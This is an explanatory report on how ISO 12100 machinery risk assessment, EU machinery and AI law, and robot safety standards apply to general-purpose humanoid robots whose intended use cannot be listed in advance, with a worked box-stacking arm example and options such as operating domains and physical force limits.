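# Risk assessment for robots and AI models with no fixed intended use

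## How machinery risk assessment starts from a stated use

In a machinery risk assessment, a designer works out how a machine could injure people, judges whether the danger is acceptable and decides what to change. Engineers do this for presses, saws, packaging lines and industrial robots. The usual method comes from ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization, and begins by stating what the machine is for and how people will predictably misuse it.

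General-purpose robots and general-purpose AI models fit that opening statement badly, because their makers cannot say in advance what buyers will do with them. A general-purpose robot is sold to carry out many tasks, including tasks its maker has not listed; a humanoid is one with a roughly human form. A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. For robots, not knowing the uses in advance is a practical problem as much as a conceptual one, because each later step of the machinery method takes its inputs from the opening statement.

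ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which means it gives concepts and principles for all machinery. Type-B standards deal with one safety aspect or one kind of safeguard, such as safety distances or interlocks, and type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. More than 500 type-B and type-C standards refer to ISO 12100, according to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the German standards committee for safety principles. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). The second draft of an ongoing revision, ISO (2025), keeps the same steps in the same order.

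### The vocabulary

Harm means physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a swinging arm, a hot surface or a live wire. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, so an arm swinging in an empty, locked room is a hazard but does not create a hazardous situation. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". ISO set these four definitions in 2010, and they are unchanged in the third draft, as reproduced by the Italian technical publisher Certifico in *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026). The standard covers only harm to people, not damage to property, the environment or domestic animals, although according to a note in the recent drafts, the same process would work for those too.

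Intended use is any use that follows the maker's "information for use provided in the instructions". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO's examples include taking the path of least resistance, acting by reflex when something goes wrong, and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances. The second draft excludes from the assessment any misuse that is illegal or that nobody could readily predict.

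### Five steps, and an arm that stacks boxes

Suppose a firm sells a robot arm for the end of a packing line. The arm stands on a fixed base in an indoor warehouse, picks cartons of up to 20 kg off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets, for two eight-hour shifts a day. Trained adults run it. The case and its figures are illustrative, but the work is very ordinary for industrial robotics. The arm has no fence at the outset, because the fence is one of the protective measures the assessment has to produce.

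The designer first determines the limits of the machine, which are the stated bounds of use, space, time and environment for the rest of the assessment. Under ISO's second draft, use limits cover the intended use and foreseeable misuse, the operating modes, the users' training and physical abilities, and other people who may come near, including visitors and children. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room people need around it. Time limits cover its working life and service intervals. Other limits cover factors such as the material it handles, the temperature, and whether it can work outdoors.

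For the arm, all this fits on a page. The arm handles cartons of up to 20 kg. It has one automatic mode and one slow mode for teaching movements. Operators and technicians work close by, and office staff and visitors walk past. The arm's reach is 2.5 m plus the overhang of a carton, and its service life is ten years. Every entry comes from the stated use, and so does the expected misuse, though less obviously. The designer writes down that an operator will sometimes reach in to free a jammed carton without stopping the arm, and can predict this only because they know the job.

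The next step is hazard identification, for which the designer has to establish what operations the machine will carry out and what people will do around it. ISO uses the word "task" only for an activity that a person performs on or near the machine, whereas sellers of general-purpose robots use it for what the robot does. The second draft has a minimum list of fifteen human tasks, from setting and programming through clearing a blockage to cleaning and corrective maintenance. For each task, the designer looks for hazards both when the machine works normally and when it malfunctions because a component fails, the software contains an error, the floor is damaged or the workpiece differs from what the machine should be handling.

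For the box-stacking arm, the hazard list soon includes a person caught between the arm and a half-built pallet, a carton that drops when the gripper loses suction, and a colleague who restarts the line while someone is still leaning in. Assessors get the operations and most of the human tasks from the stated use. They also use it to identify deviations. A wet carton or a 30 kg one counts as a malfunction condition only because somebody wrote down what a normal carton is.

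The designer then estimates the risk of each hazardous situation. ISO breaks risk into severity (S) and probability (P). Probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard (E), how likely a hazardous event is to occur (O), and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm (A), so P = f(E, O, A). ISO does not prescribe the function f. A companion technical report, ISO/TR 14121-2, describes several methods used in practice, and ISO accepts that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible. The elements of risk for the operator who reaches in to clear a jam are as follows.

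| Element of risk | What the designer weighs | The operator clearing a jam | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (S) | Slight injury, serious injury or death; one person or several | Death: a loaded arm can crush a head or chest against the pallet | Speed and mass of the arm, and the carton weight in the stated use |
| Exposure (E) | Why people enter the hazard zone, how often, for how long and how many of them | Five jams a shift at two minutes each: 20 minutes in a 16-hour day, about 2% of running time | Shift pattern, line speed and carton type, all in the stated use |
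| Hazardous event (O) | Reliability data, accident history, comparison with other machines | The arm resumes its cycle with the operator in reach | Component data, and records from other arms that do the same job |
| Possibility of avoidance (A) | Skill and awareness of the person, speed of onset, room to escape | Poor: the operator knows that the arm moves, but it arrives faster than a person can step back | Training and layout in the stated use |

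Two of ISO's rules for this step guard against underestimating risk. The designer must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if its probability is not high. The designer also must not presume that the risk is low because there is a clean accident record or no record at all. This second rule has little effect on the maker of the arm, since other warehouses have run similar arms for years, but it is a greater burden for anyone with a new kind of machine.

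Evaluation means deciding whether the risk needs to be reduced. ISO sets no numerical threshold but lists conditions for adequate risk reduction. The first is that the designer has considered all operating conditions and all intervention procedures, which assumes that someone can list them. The designer may also compare the machine with a similar one that meets its type-C standard, provided that the intended use, foreseeable misuse and conditions of use are comparable. ISO gives the example of a band saw for meat and a band saw for wood, where the difference in material alone calls for a new assessment. The risk from the arm has to be reduced because it could kill the operator, who is in its way every day and has little chance of getting clear.

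Risk reduction, the last step, follows a fixed order of preference. Inherently safe design comes first, which means changing the machine itself, for instance by limiting its force, mass or speed, or by making a gap too narrow for a hand to enter. ISO ranks it highest because it is the only measure that can eliminate a hazard, and because built-in properties tend to keep working, whereas safeguards can fail or be bypassed and users may not follow instructions. Safeguarding comes second. It includes guards such as fences, and protective devices such as light curtains that stop the machine when someone crosses them. Information for use comes third, and includes the manual, warnings and training requirements. A maker may not substitute it for the other two.

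The maker of the arm can fit a gripper that holds its carton when the power fails, and conveyor guides that halve the number of jams, which cuts the operator's exposure from 20 minutes a day to 10. Neither change removes the crushing hazard, because an arm that has to lift 20 kg at the pace of a packing line will always be strong and fast enough to hurt someone. The maker therefore adds a fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate stops the arm, and the arm cannot restart until the gate is shut. The manual addresses the remaining risks by specifying the maximum carton weight, how to clear a jam, and who may open the gate.

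The designer then repeats the process, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. For example, a gate that swings shut behind a technician lets a colleague restart the arm while the technician is inside. ISO also requires the designer to consider the incentive to defeat a measure. If each opening of the gate stops production for ten minutes, the designer should expect operators to bypass the interlock.

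The fence works because the arm does all its work in one place and nobody needs to be there while it runs. Both facts come from the stated use, so there is no reason to expect a fence to suit other kinds of use.

### The maker writes the baseline

The maker chooses where the risk assessment starts, because intended use is defined as use that agrees with the information for use, which the maker writes. If the manual allows 20 kg cartons, the maker has to assess the machine's use with that weight. If the manual for the same hardware allows only 10 kg, the assessment of intended use is easier.

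This process is somewhat circular. Information for use is the third and weakest kind of protective measure, in which the maker records the risks that remain after design and safeguards. It also defines the intended use that the whole assessment started from. A maker who finds an awkward risk late in the process can therefore exclude the activity that creates it from the intended use by adding a sentence to the manual.

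The main check on stating too narrow a use is that designers must also consider foreseeable misuse. If buyers will predictably load 20 kg cartons onto a 10 kg machine, the designer has to take this into account whatever the manual says. Another check is the rule that instructions and warnings can't substitute for safe design and safeguards. Both work tolerably well for a robot arm with a suction gripper at the end of a conveyor, because anyone who looks at it can guess what buyers will do with it. They work much less well for a machine with two hands and no particular job, because its uses are harder to predict. A maker who candidly writes "general-purpose" in the manual has the opposite problem, since the intended use then has no clear limits and neither does the assessment based on it. Even ISO's definition of a machine refers to parts joined together "for a specific application".

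The second and third drafts of the revision change the wording slightly, defining intended use as use in accordance with the information for use and omitting the words "provided in the instructions". ISO counts signs, signals, diagrams and photos as information for use, so the baseline may come to include somewhat more than the handbook, though all of it still comes from the maker.

### A revision that has failed twice

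The 2010 edition remains in force because ISO has not finished its replacement. According to DIN, the committee first planned a limited amendment, partly to align the standard with the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It then found that the fifteen-year-old text needed a more extensive revision. The first draft went to a vote in December 2024. Members of CEN, the European standards committee, rejected it, and the consultation drew nearly 900 comments.

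The second draft, dated October 2025, won majority support among the voting members of both ISO and CEN but failed in both, because neither body accepts a simple majority. ISO requires approval from at least 75% of the members casting a vote, and CEN uses its own formula. Voting on a third draft ran from 20 July to 15 September 2026. Certifico (2026) recorded the closing date in an entry of 22 September but gave no result. Under ISO's stage codes, the committee can now either register the text as a final draft or hold another ballot on a new draft.

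Two disputes have delayed the revision of ISO 12100. One concerns guards for moving transmission parts such as belts and gears, where the second draft allowed more options than the Regulation does. The other concerns the term "tolerable risk", which the drafts introduce for the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, with legal requirements as the minimum. France set out its objections in April 2026, in slides available as IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision, Evolution, and Conflict with Regulation* (2026). It argues that a new flowchart would let manufacturers stop early and "accept risks that could have been reduced", and it announced that it would vote no again unless the draft changed on both points. In CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage*, the European Trade Union Confederation also objects to "tolerable risk", arguing that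 the Regulation recognises only "residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after protective measures.

The third draft resolves one of the two issues. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, the committee aligned the clause on transmission parts with the Regulation but left the flowchart unchanged. A third failure is therefore quite possible. The European Commission's deadline for adopting the new standard passed in January 2026, and Certifico warns that the Regulation may begin to apply without a type-A standard to support it.

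The outcome matters less for general-purpose robots than the length of the dispute might suggest, because neither contested point changes the first step. Whichever text is adopted, the designer of a humanoid will have to begin by stating what it is for. The drafts add limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of data used for training, to the limits the designer should consider, and they add "unintended self-evolving behaviour" to the causes of malfunction. But IBF Solutions regards the third draft as essentially an editorial revision, and expects it to disappoint readers who hope for specific guidance on AI or cybersecurity.

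### The example robot

The method can be tested step by step on one example, a humanoid robot that is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports these as the averages for current models. It was written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, which drew on a database of more than 160 models from over 120 companies. Like nearly all current models, the robot has a hard shell. It walks on two legs and has two arms with hands. Its maker offers it for factories, shops and homes, one for each market that Prather and Keller distinguish: industrial, public or commercial, and domestic.

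The robot is dynamically stable, which means that it stays upright only while its control system is working. The box-stacking arm can stop dead when somebody opens the gate and be the safer for it. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, and Prather and Keller warn that a machine of over 60 kg could trap whatever is underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. (ISO 12100 would count the toddlers and the elderly people, and leave out the pets.)

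The instructions for the example humanoid robot describe what it can do but contain no closed list of tasks. A designer could find the heaviest load, the hours of work and the training of the people nearby in a paragraph of the arm's manual. With a little knowledge of packing lines, the designer could also work out how many times a day somebody would reach in. The humanoid's manual gives its height, its weight and the most it can lift, but a designer cannot tell from it whether the robot will be lifting a crate, a pan of hot oil or a child, or who will be standing next to it. A shop owner who buys one to fill shelves may know these things, but the maker does not know them when the assessment is due.

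## Deciding who must assess the robot, and under which rules

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a machine must ensure that somebody assesses its risks. Finding out who that is for a humanoid requires first settling whether the robot is legally a machine. The legal definition depends on the robot's application, which the maker of a general-purpose robot has trouble stating.

### What counts as a machine

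The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines machinery in Article 3 as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. The parts must be "joined together for a specific application". The definition also covers an assembly that lacks only its software, provided that the software is for "the specific application foreseen by the manufacturer". The maker of a palletising robot therefore can't make it count as unfinished by leaving out the stacking program.

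Partly completed machinery is an assembly that is not yet machinery because it "cannot in itself perform a specific application". It must also be "only intended to be incorporated into or assembled with" machinery or other equipment. A simple example is a motor unit that another firm will build into a conveyor.

Article 3 does not define "specific application". The closest thing to a definition is in recital 21, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which explains the term as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed". Recital 12 describes the advanced machines already on the market as working on defined tasks in structured environments, where they can learn new actions. The drafters expected later machines to cope with unstructured environments such as construction sites, but they did not mention machines whose tasks nobody has defined.

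On a strict reading, the example humanoid is not machinery, because its instructions contain no well-defined operations. It is also not partly completed machinery, because it works by itself and its maker does not intend it to become part of anything else. A court is unlikely to accept this reading, since the Regulation would then cover a hand-cranked hoist, which Article 3 expressly includes, but not a 66 kg walking robot.

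On a broader reading, "picking up, carrying and putting down objects" is the specific application, so the humanoid counts as machinery. This result is more sensible, but the reading leaves the word "specific" with little meaning and gives the risk assessor little information.

Official guidance may favour one reading but cannot impose it. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, describes the Commission's planned guide to the Regulation as "purely supportive and non-binding". IBF Solutions reports that the guide is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that the first draft chapters are dated 18 October.

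### How industry handles an arm that can do many jobs

Makers of industrial robot arms have long had a milder form of this problem. The same arm can weld, paint or stack boxes, and the manufacturer may not know which when it ships the arm. ISO (2025) divides its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, into two parts "in recognition of the variable nature of hazards with different uses". Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the finished application and is mainly for the integrator, the firm that fits the robot to that application and assesses the result.

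Under Part 1, the arm's manufacturer does the safety work that does not depend on the job. This includes measuring the arm's stopping time and distance, providing an emergency stop, and building in functions that limit speed or motion. The integrator then adds whatever the job requires. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a "robot application" includes the tool on the end of the arm, the defined intended use, the task program and the workpiece. If the maker of the box-stacking arm had sold only the arm, an integrator would have chosen the gripper, learned the weight of the cartons and put up the fence.

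The integrator cannot just work through a list of hazards, because ISO (2025) accepts in Part 2 that the range of applications makes it "not possible to provide a list of all significant hazards". ISO contrasts a small, harmful load such as a hot metal bolt with a large, harmless one such as a box of paper tissues. The same arm could carry either, so whoever assesses the risk has to know which it will carry. Part 2 likewise covers only misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, and the integrator has usually seen the factory where the robot will be used.

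ISO takes the same approach to robots that share a workspace with people. It avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe enough to work beside a person may become unsafe when someone fits it with a blade.

The integrator arrangement does not require a complete list of uses at the time of manufacture. The parties must still state a use, but they can wait until somebody knows what it is. An integrator must then be available with the skill to assess the application and the authority to change it. The buyer can take on this role, since ISO allows a user to act as the integrator. A car factory with its own robotics engineers could do so fairly easily.

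### A humanoid straight from the box

Suppose a shop owner unpacks the example humanoid, charges it and tells it to move cartons from the stockroom to the shelves. The next day the owner asks it to clear up broken glass. These are two applications, and neither has an integrator, because nobody has fitted a tool, written a task program or redesigned the room.

The maker might call the robot partly completed machinery, as ISO does with industrial arms. The maker would then have to meet only the relevant safety requirements of the Regulation and issue a declaration of incorporation. Whoever completed the machine would take on the manufacturer's duties for the finished product. A person who manufactures machinery and puts it into service for their own use is a manufacturer under Article 3, and under recital 35 has all the related obligations. A shop owner who completed the robot for their own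 use would therefore have to arrange a full risk assessment and prepare technical documentation.

This has some merit, since the owner knows the shop and the maker does not. But the owner can't judge whether the balance controller is reliable, and is unlikely to get the design data needed to find out. The legal argument is also weak, because partly completed machinery needs "further construction" before it can perform its application, and speaking to a robot is not construction. In a household, it would be absurd to require a parent to draw up a technical file before the robot could unload the dishwasher.

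The classification can make sense in a factory, where an integrator may fit special hands, mark out a work area and connect the robot to the other machines on the line. The maker has the strongest case if it sells the robot only through integrators. If it also advertises the robot to households as ready to use, it will struggle to argue that the robot is "only intended" for incorporation into something else.

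If the humanoid is a complete machine, the maker has the whole duty of assessing the risks, drawing up the technical documentation, signing the EU declaration of conformity and applying the CE marking, which shows buyers that the product meets the applicable EU requirements. The robot must be safe in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable conditions. If consumers may use it, the maker should allow for their lack of knowledge and experience. Recital 32 extends the assessment to software updates that the maker foresees and to risks from any intended evolution of the robot's behaviour.

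The case for this classification is that the maker knows the design, which is also the reason the drafters gave for making conformity assessment solely the manufacturer's obligation. The maker can also change the hardware and controls at least some of the software, and the buyer receives a product that somebody has already assessed. The drawback is that the maker knows less than anyone else involved about what the robot will do.

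As an employer, the shop owner may still have to examine the hazards of the particular shop under national law, because the Regulation lets member states set rules to protect workers and others during the installation and use of machinery. A distributor who adds skills to the robot before delivery may take over the manufacturer's duties if those skills could affect compliance, and so may anyone who later makes a substantial modification.

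The remaining possibility is that other legislation covers a home humanoid as a consumer product. Selling a machine to consumers does not in itself take it out of the Regulation, but the Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" to the extent that they fall under the directives on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. Recital 18 gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that its maker sells only to households could perhaps qualify for this exclusion.

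One argument for this view is that the robot, like other appliances, does household work for people with no technical training. The maker would still be responsible for its safety, but not under the Machinery Regulation. However, unlike a washing machine, which stays in one place and does one kind of job, a humanoid walks about, falls over and picks up knives. These mechanical risks are closer to the risks machinery law usually covers. The exclusion also fits the example robot poorly because its maker offers it to factories and shops too. A separate home edition would fit the exclusion better, but then two physically identical robots could come under different laws because they are labelled for different markets.

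The complete-machine classification fits best for shops and homes, because the robot is ready to work on delivery and no competent person stands between the maker and the user. For factories, the maker can reasonably leave each application to an integrator. The maker of the example humanoid therefore has to carry out the full assessment for two of its three markets before it knows how the robot will be used.

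Many manufacturers can assess conformity themselves, but those making products listed in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Part A covers machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. The humanoid's maker would therefore need an outside assessment if the robot relied on such a system to keep clear of people.

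The Commission could also add humanoids to Part A as a category. Under Article 6, it would have to find a serious inherent potential risk and at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods". Humanoids probably meet both conditions. But the Commission also has to consider past accidents, including data from at least the preceding four years, and there cannot be much of that data because humanoids have barely reached the market.

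### What the standards cover

The classification determines who assesses the robot. Standards give the assessor detailed requirements. They are voluntary, but if a maker follows a harmonised standard, the product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. A European standard gains this effect when the EU publishes its reference in the *Official Journal*. Without such a standard, the maker has to show by other means that the robot is safe enough.

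No ISO standard covers the whole of the example robot. The table shows what three standards, published or in preparation, contribute.

| Standard | Stage | What it covers on the example humanoid | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, industrial robots | Published in February 2025 | The arms and hands in a factory, once an integrator has fitted the robot to a job | Places open to the public, household use, hazards from moving about on a mobile platform, lifting people, and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid |
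| ISO 13482, service robots | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement in the approval phase | Personal and commercial use, including physical contact with people | Industrial and medical use |
| ISO 25785-1, dynamically stable industrial robots | Committee draft | Balance and movement in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access | Shops open to customers, homes, robots that an operator steers throughout, dangerous loads, and integration into an application |

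ISO 10218 has the best method for a machine with many uses, but it covers only factories where everyone present is a working adult. Part 1's exclusions include settings with public access or people of all ages, service robots, and consumer products. Part 2 also excludes mobility hazards when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. An integrator could use the standard to assess a humanoid's hands at a workbench, but would need something else to assess the robot's walking.

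ISO 13482 covers the places that ISO 10218 omits. ISO registered the final draft of the new edition for formal approval in July 2025. The draft applies to service robots in personal and commercial settings, and considers the conditions under which people and robots touch. This makes it the natural starting point for a humanoid in a home or shop. But it excludes industrial use, so a maker who also sells the same model to factories can't rely on this standard alone.

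The draft of ISO 25785-1 is the standard that deals most directly with robots falling over. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", another term for dynamic stability, whether they have legs or wheels and however many arms they have. ISO limits the draft to industrial environments and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots elsewhere. Toddlers and elderly people, whom a falling humanoid could trap, are therefore mostly outside the draft's scope.

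Part 1 of ISO 25785 covers the robot itself. ISO plans a Part 2 on integration, which would divide the work as ISO 10218 does. Part 1 considers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, so until Part 2 exists, the standard has no equivalent of the integrator in ISO 10218 who has visited the site.

These boundaries are hard to apply to a robot that walks between areas. A stockroom closed to customers may count as an industrial environment while the adjoining sales floor does not, so the humanoid could move from the scope of one standard to another while carrying a carton between them. A maker could build the robot to meet the stricter requirement on each point, but the requirements for dynamically stable robots are still in draft.

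ISO is also drafting a standard, ISO 25874, that might bring the two branches closer together by setting out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. The working draft excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it seems more likely to fill gaps between those standards than to replace them.

Much of this work will come too late for the change in EU law. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide for the French publication *Robot Magazine*, prepared in part by checking five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots. None of the five had been published as of September 2026.

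Even the published standard for industrial robots has only temporary status. According to IBF Solutions, the EU harmonised the European versions of both parts of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive, which had less than five months left. The European Commission has been reviewing around 670 existing standards for use under the new Regulation, and plans to add restrictions where they do not cover the Regulation's new requirements, including those on AI.

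### EU law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. A humanoid that counts as a machine also comes under the EU's AI Act if AI affects its safety, but the relationship between the two laws changed in 2026.

The AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a group that can include AI that is a safety component of a machine, or is itself the machine. The original Act listed machinery law in Section A of its Annex I, so the high-risk duties would have applied to such systems directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation. On 8 July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that moved machinery to Section B. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, such as the rule for classifying it and an article on testing in real-world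 conditions. The change took effect on 27 July. (The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models are a separate matter.)

The Omnibus keeps the high-risk requirements by obliging the Commission to write them into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy, as well as those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and serious-incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the amendment as a late proposal that "long remained contentious".

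For a humanoid maker, the main practical benefit is that it should not need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks in Europe, makes this point in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), giving a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that both laws might have covered. It also cautions that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

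The new AI requirements may start up to eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation does. The Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full during that time. Until machinery standards on AI are available, the maker may use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that its high-risk AI meets the Regulation's AI requirements.

The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. If a robot uses a single AI model for most of its behaviour, including folding laundry and controlling its arms, that model could meet the second test even if nobody designed it as a safety device. Whether it is high-risk depends on the remaining conditions in Article 6(1).

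A specific application is still needed. The Omnibus changes where the AI requirements will appear, but it does not change the definitions of machinery and partly completed machinery.

### The United States and China

The United States has no close counterpart to the Machinery Regulation, and its federal workplace safety law mainly puts duties on employers. For industrial robots, the country shares the ISO approach. The Robot Report describes work to adopt the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 in the American standard R15.06 and its Canadian equivalent, Z434. If the national versions keep ISO's scope, they will help an American factory that hires an integrator but do little for a household that buys a humanoid online.

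China is planning standards for humanoids as a product category. In August 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline proposing at least 100 key standards by 2028, which more than 200 companies would promote and implement. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists capability testing, application scenarios, safety governance and ethics among the planned subjects. The ministry took public comments until 23 September.

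China's market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoid robots, as Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in October. One covers how the robots perceive their surroundings.

The Chinese draft defines humanoids as AI-driven devices with human-like forms and capabilities that can "autonomously perform complex tasks". A robot can meet that definition without a specific application, so its maker would avoid the difficulty at the start of the European process. The draft also calls for a standard way to grade what humanoids can do. A buyer could use such grades to check whether a robot can carry a pan of hot oil across a kitchen, but someone would still have to assess whether it should do so with a child in the room.

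## Setting the robot's limits without a list of tasks

The maker of the box-stacking arm could take the limits of the machine from a job description, but the humanoid's maker has to base them on something else. That choice determines which hazards the assessor looks for, whose exposure counts and which protective measures can work.

### Why "humanoid" sets no limits

The product category helps set a band saw's limits, but "humanoid" is too vague to do the same for a robot. The study group behind Prather and Keller advises against defining the term at all. A definition based on any one feature, such as two legs or a head, would be too restrictive to be useful. A definition that accepted any human-like feature would need many subclasses, which would bring back the original problem. Agility Robotics also finds the word vague and prefers to call its humanoid, Digit, a dynamically stable industrial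 mobile manipulator, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

The study group proposes classifying all robots by their physical capabilities, behaviours and application features. Physical capabilities, such as how the robot moves and grips, come from the hardware. Behaviours, such as how it replans its steps or responds to an emergency stop, depend largely on software. Application features describe where the robot works and with whom. The group argues that manipulation, mobility and human interaction matter for almost all robots, so a common classification would help identify which existing standards apply to a particular humanoid.

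The group gives example scales for each feature. The three physical scales run from 0 to 4. The box-stacking arm and the example humanoid score as follows.

| Scale | Box-stacking arm | Example humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 2: one arm that can move in at least three independent ways | 4: two such arms with overlapping workspaces |
| Mobility | 0: fixed to the floor | 3: balances actively and can take steps |
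| Human interaction | 1: people communicate with it through a device such as a handheld controller | 4: can exchange objects with people by hand |

The humanoid's mobility score would rise to 4 if it could steady itself on a handrail. Its interaction score is debatable because the group mentions "human-friendly hands" at level 4 and the robot has a hard shell. If its hands were less suitable, it would score 3, for two-way communication by voice and camera.

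These scores stay the same when the robot moves from a factory to a home. The move is reflected instead on an application scale that the group calls interaction complexity. The robot scores 2 among trained workers and 3 among untrained people, and it needs to reach 4 if children, elderly people or medical patients are present. The classification therefore describes what the robot can do, but the maker still has to declare where and with whom it may operate.

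### A short list of tasks

The most conventional way to set limits is to name a few tasks and forbid the rest. For each task, the maker states limits on the load, the route, the people nearby and the working hours, as the arm's maker did. UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, forbids all other uses by telling users not to use its product "in scenarios beyond those specified in this manual".

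This lets every later step of ISO 12100 work as usual, but a humanoid allowed only to carry cartons has to compete commercially with a conveyor. Prather and Keller note that humanoids cannot match traditional automation for speed, precision or heavy lifting, and that their economic case may depend on one design serving many purposes.

A task list has failed if owners routinely give the robot other jobs. The maker can often predict this from customer enquiries. Those jobs then count as foreseeable misuse, which the maker has to assess anyway.

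### An operating domain

Developers of self-driving cars had a similar problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that it is impossible to list every conceivable driving situation. Developers instead declare an operational design domain, which ISO 34501 defines as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, 2025). These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and road type. For example, a developer might restrict a car to one city in dry weather.

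A general-purpose robot's operating domain is the set of places, people, objects and conditions that its maker declares it fit to handle. The maker chooses the relevant attributes and sets a checkable limit for each, such as a maximum floor slope. It then tests the robot across the domain and decides how the robot or its owner will notice when conditions go outside it.

The maker also has to decide whether conditions it forgot to mention fall within the robot's limits. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, describe two modes in OpenODD, a format for specifying driving domains. The restrictive mode excludes anything unlisted, and the permissive mode includes it. Developers can choose a mode for each attribute. A humanoid's maker could safely use the permissive mode for the colour of the walls, but should use the restrictive mode for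 who is in the room.

The driving standards also allow for a car with no such restrictions. A Level 5 system, the highest level of driving automation, can drive in all road conditions a human driver could manage. ISO 34503 does not require a domain for it because the domain is unlimited, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). A maker that calls its humanoid "general-purpose" and states no domain is in effect claiming the household equivalent of Level 5.

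A driving domain can leave out the task because the task is always driving. Felske and colleagues adapted the idea to farm machines and had to add a layer for the work process, since threshing and sowing impose their own limits. A humanoid's work varies far more, so a similar layer could turn into the task list the maker couldn't write. A partial substitute is to limit the weight, temperature, sharpness and contents of the objects the robot may handle. This would exclude a pan of hot oil without mentioning frying.

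The main difficulty is testing the domain and keeping the robot inside it. OpenODD makes operators responsible for staying within the domain, which is reasonable for a company with a fleet of vehicles but harder on a parent with a robot in the kitchen. The robot can monitor some boundaries itself, such as the light level, but others are more difficult. A rule against working near children, for example, depends on the robot recognising a child, even one under a blanket. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well.

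If the maker's staff steer the robot remotely through difficult jobs, the domain should cover the staff too. Researchers studying autonomous ships have proposed an "operational envelope" that includes the human operators' capabilities and the fallback arrangements.

An operating domain has failed if the robot keeps working after conditions move outside it, or if the robot stops so often that owners look for ways around the restriction.

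### Physical bounds

A maker can also leave the tasks and surroundings unspecified and limit the robot's mass, speed, force and payload. The maker builds these limits into the hardware, or into controls that the task software can't override, and measures the results. Robot arms that work near people already have such settings. Doosan Robotics' *Product Usage and Risk Assessment* describes functions that limit an arm's force, momentum, speed and position.

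Effective limits for a walking robot may be very restrictive. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a German safety guide, reports collision tests with the Unitree G1, a humanoid that is 132 cm tall and weighs 35 kg. When the robot walked forwards at about 1 m/s, its abdomen hit the measuring device with about 530 N of force. The guide gives 220 N as the ISO 10218-2 pain threshold for a person's abdomen in a collision that does not trap the person.

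In a simple model of such an impact, peak force is proportional to speed and to the square root of the moving mass. If the 66 kg example humanoid is built like the G1, its peak force at 1 m/s would be roughly 530 × √(66/35) ≈ 730 N. To stay below 220 N, it would have to slow to 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of normal human walking pace.

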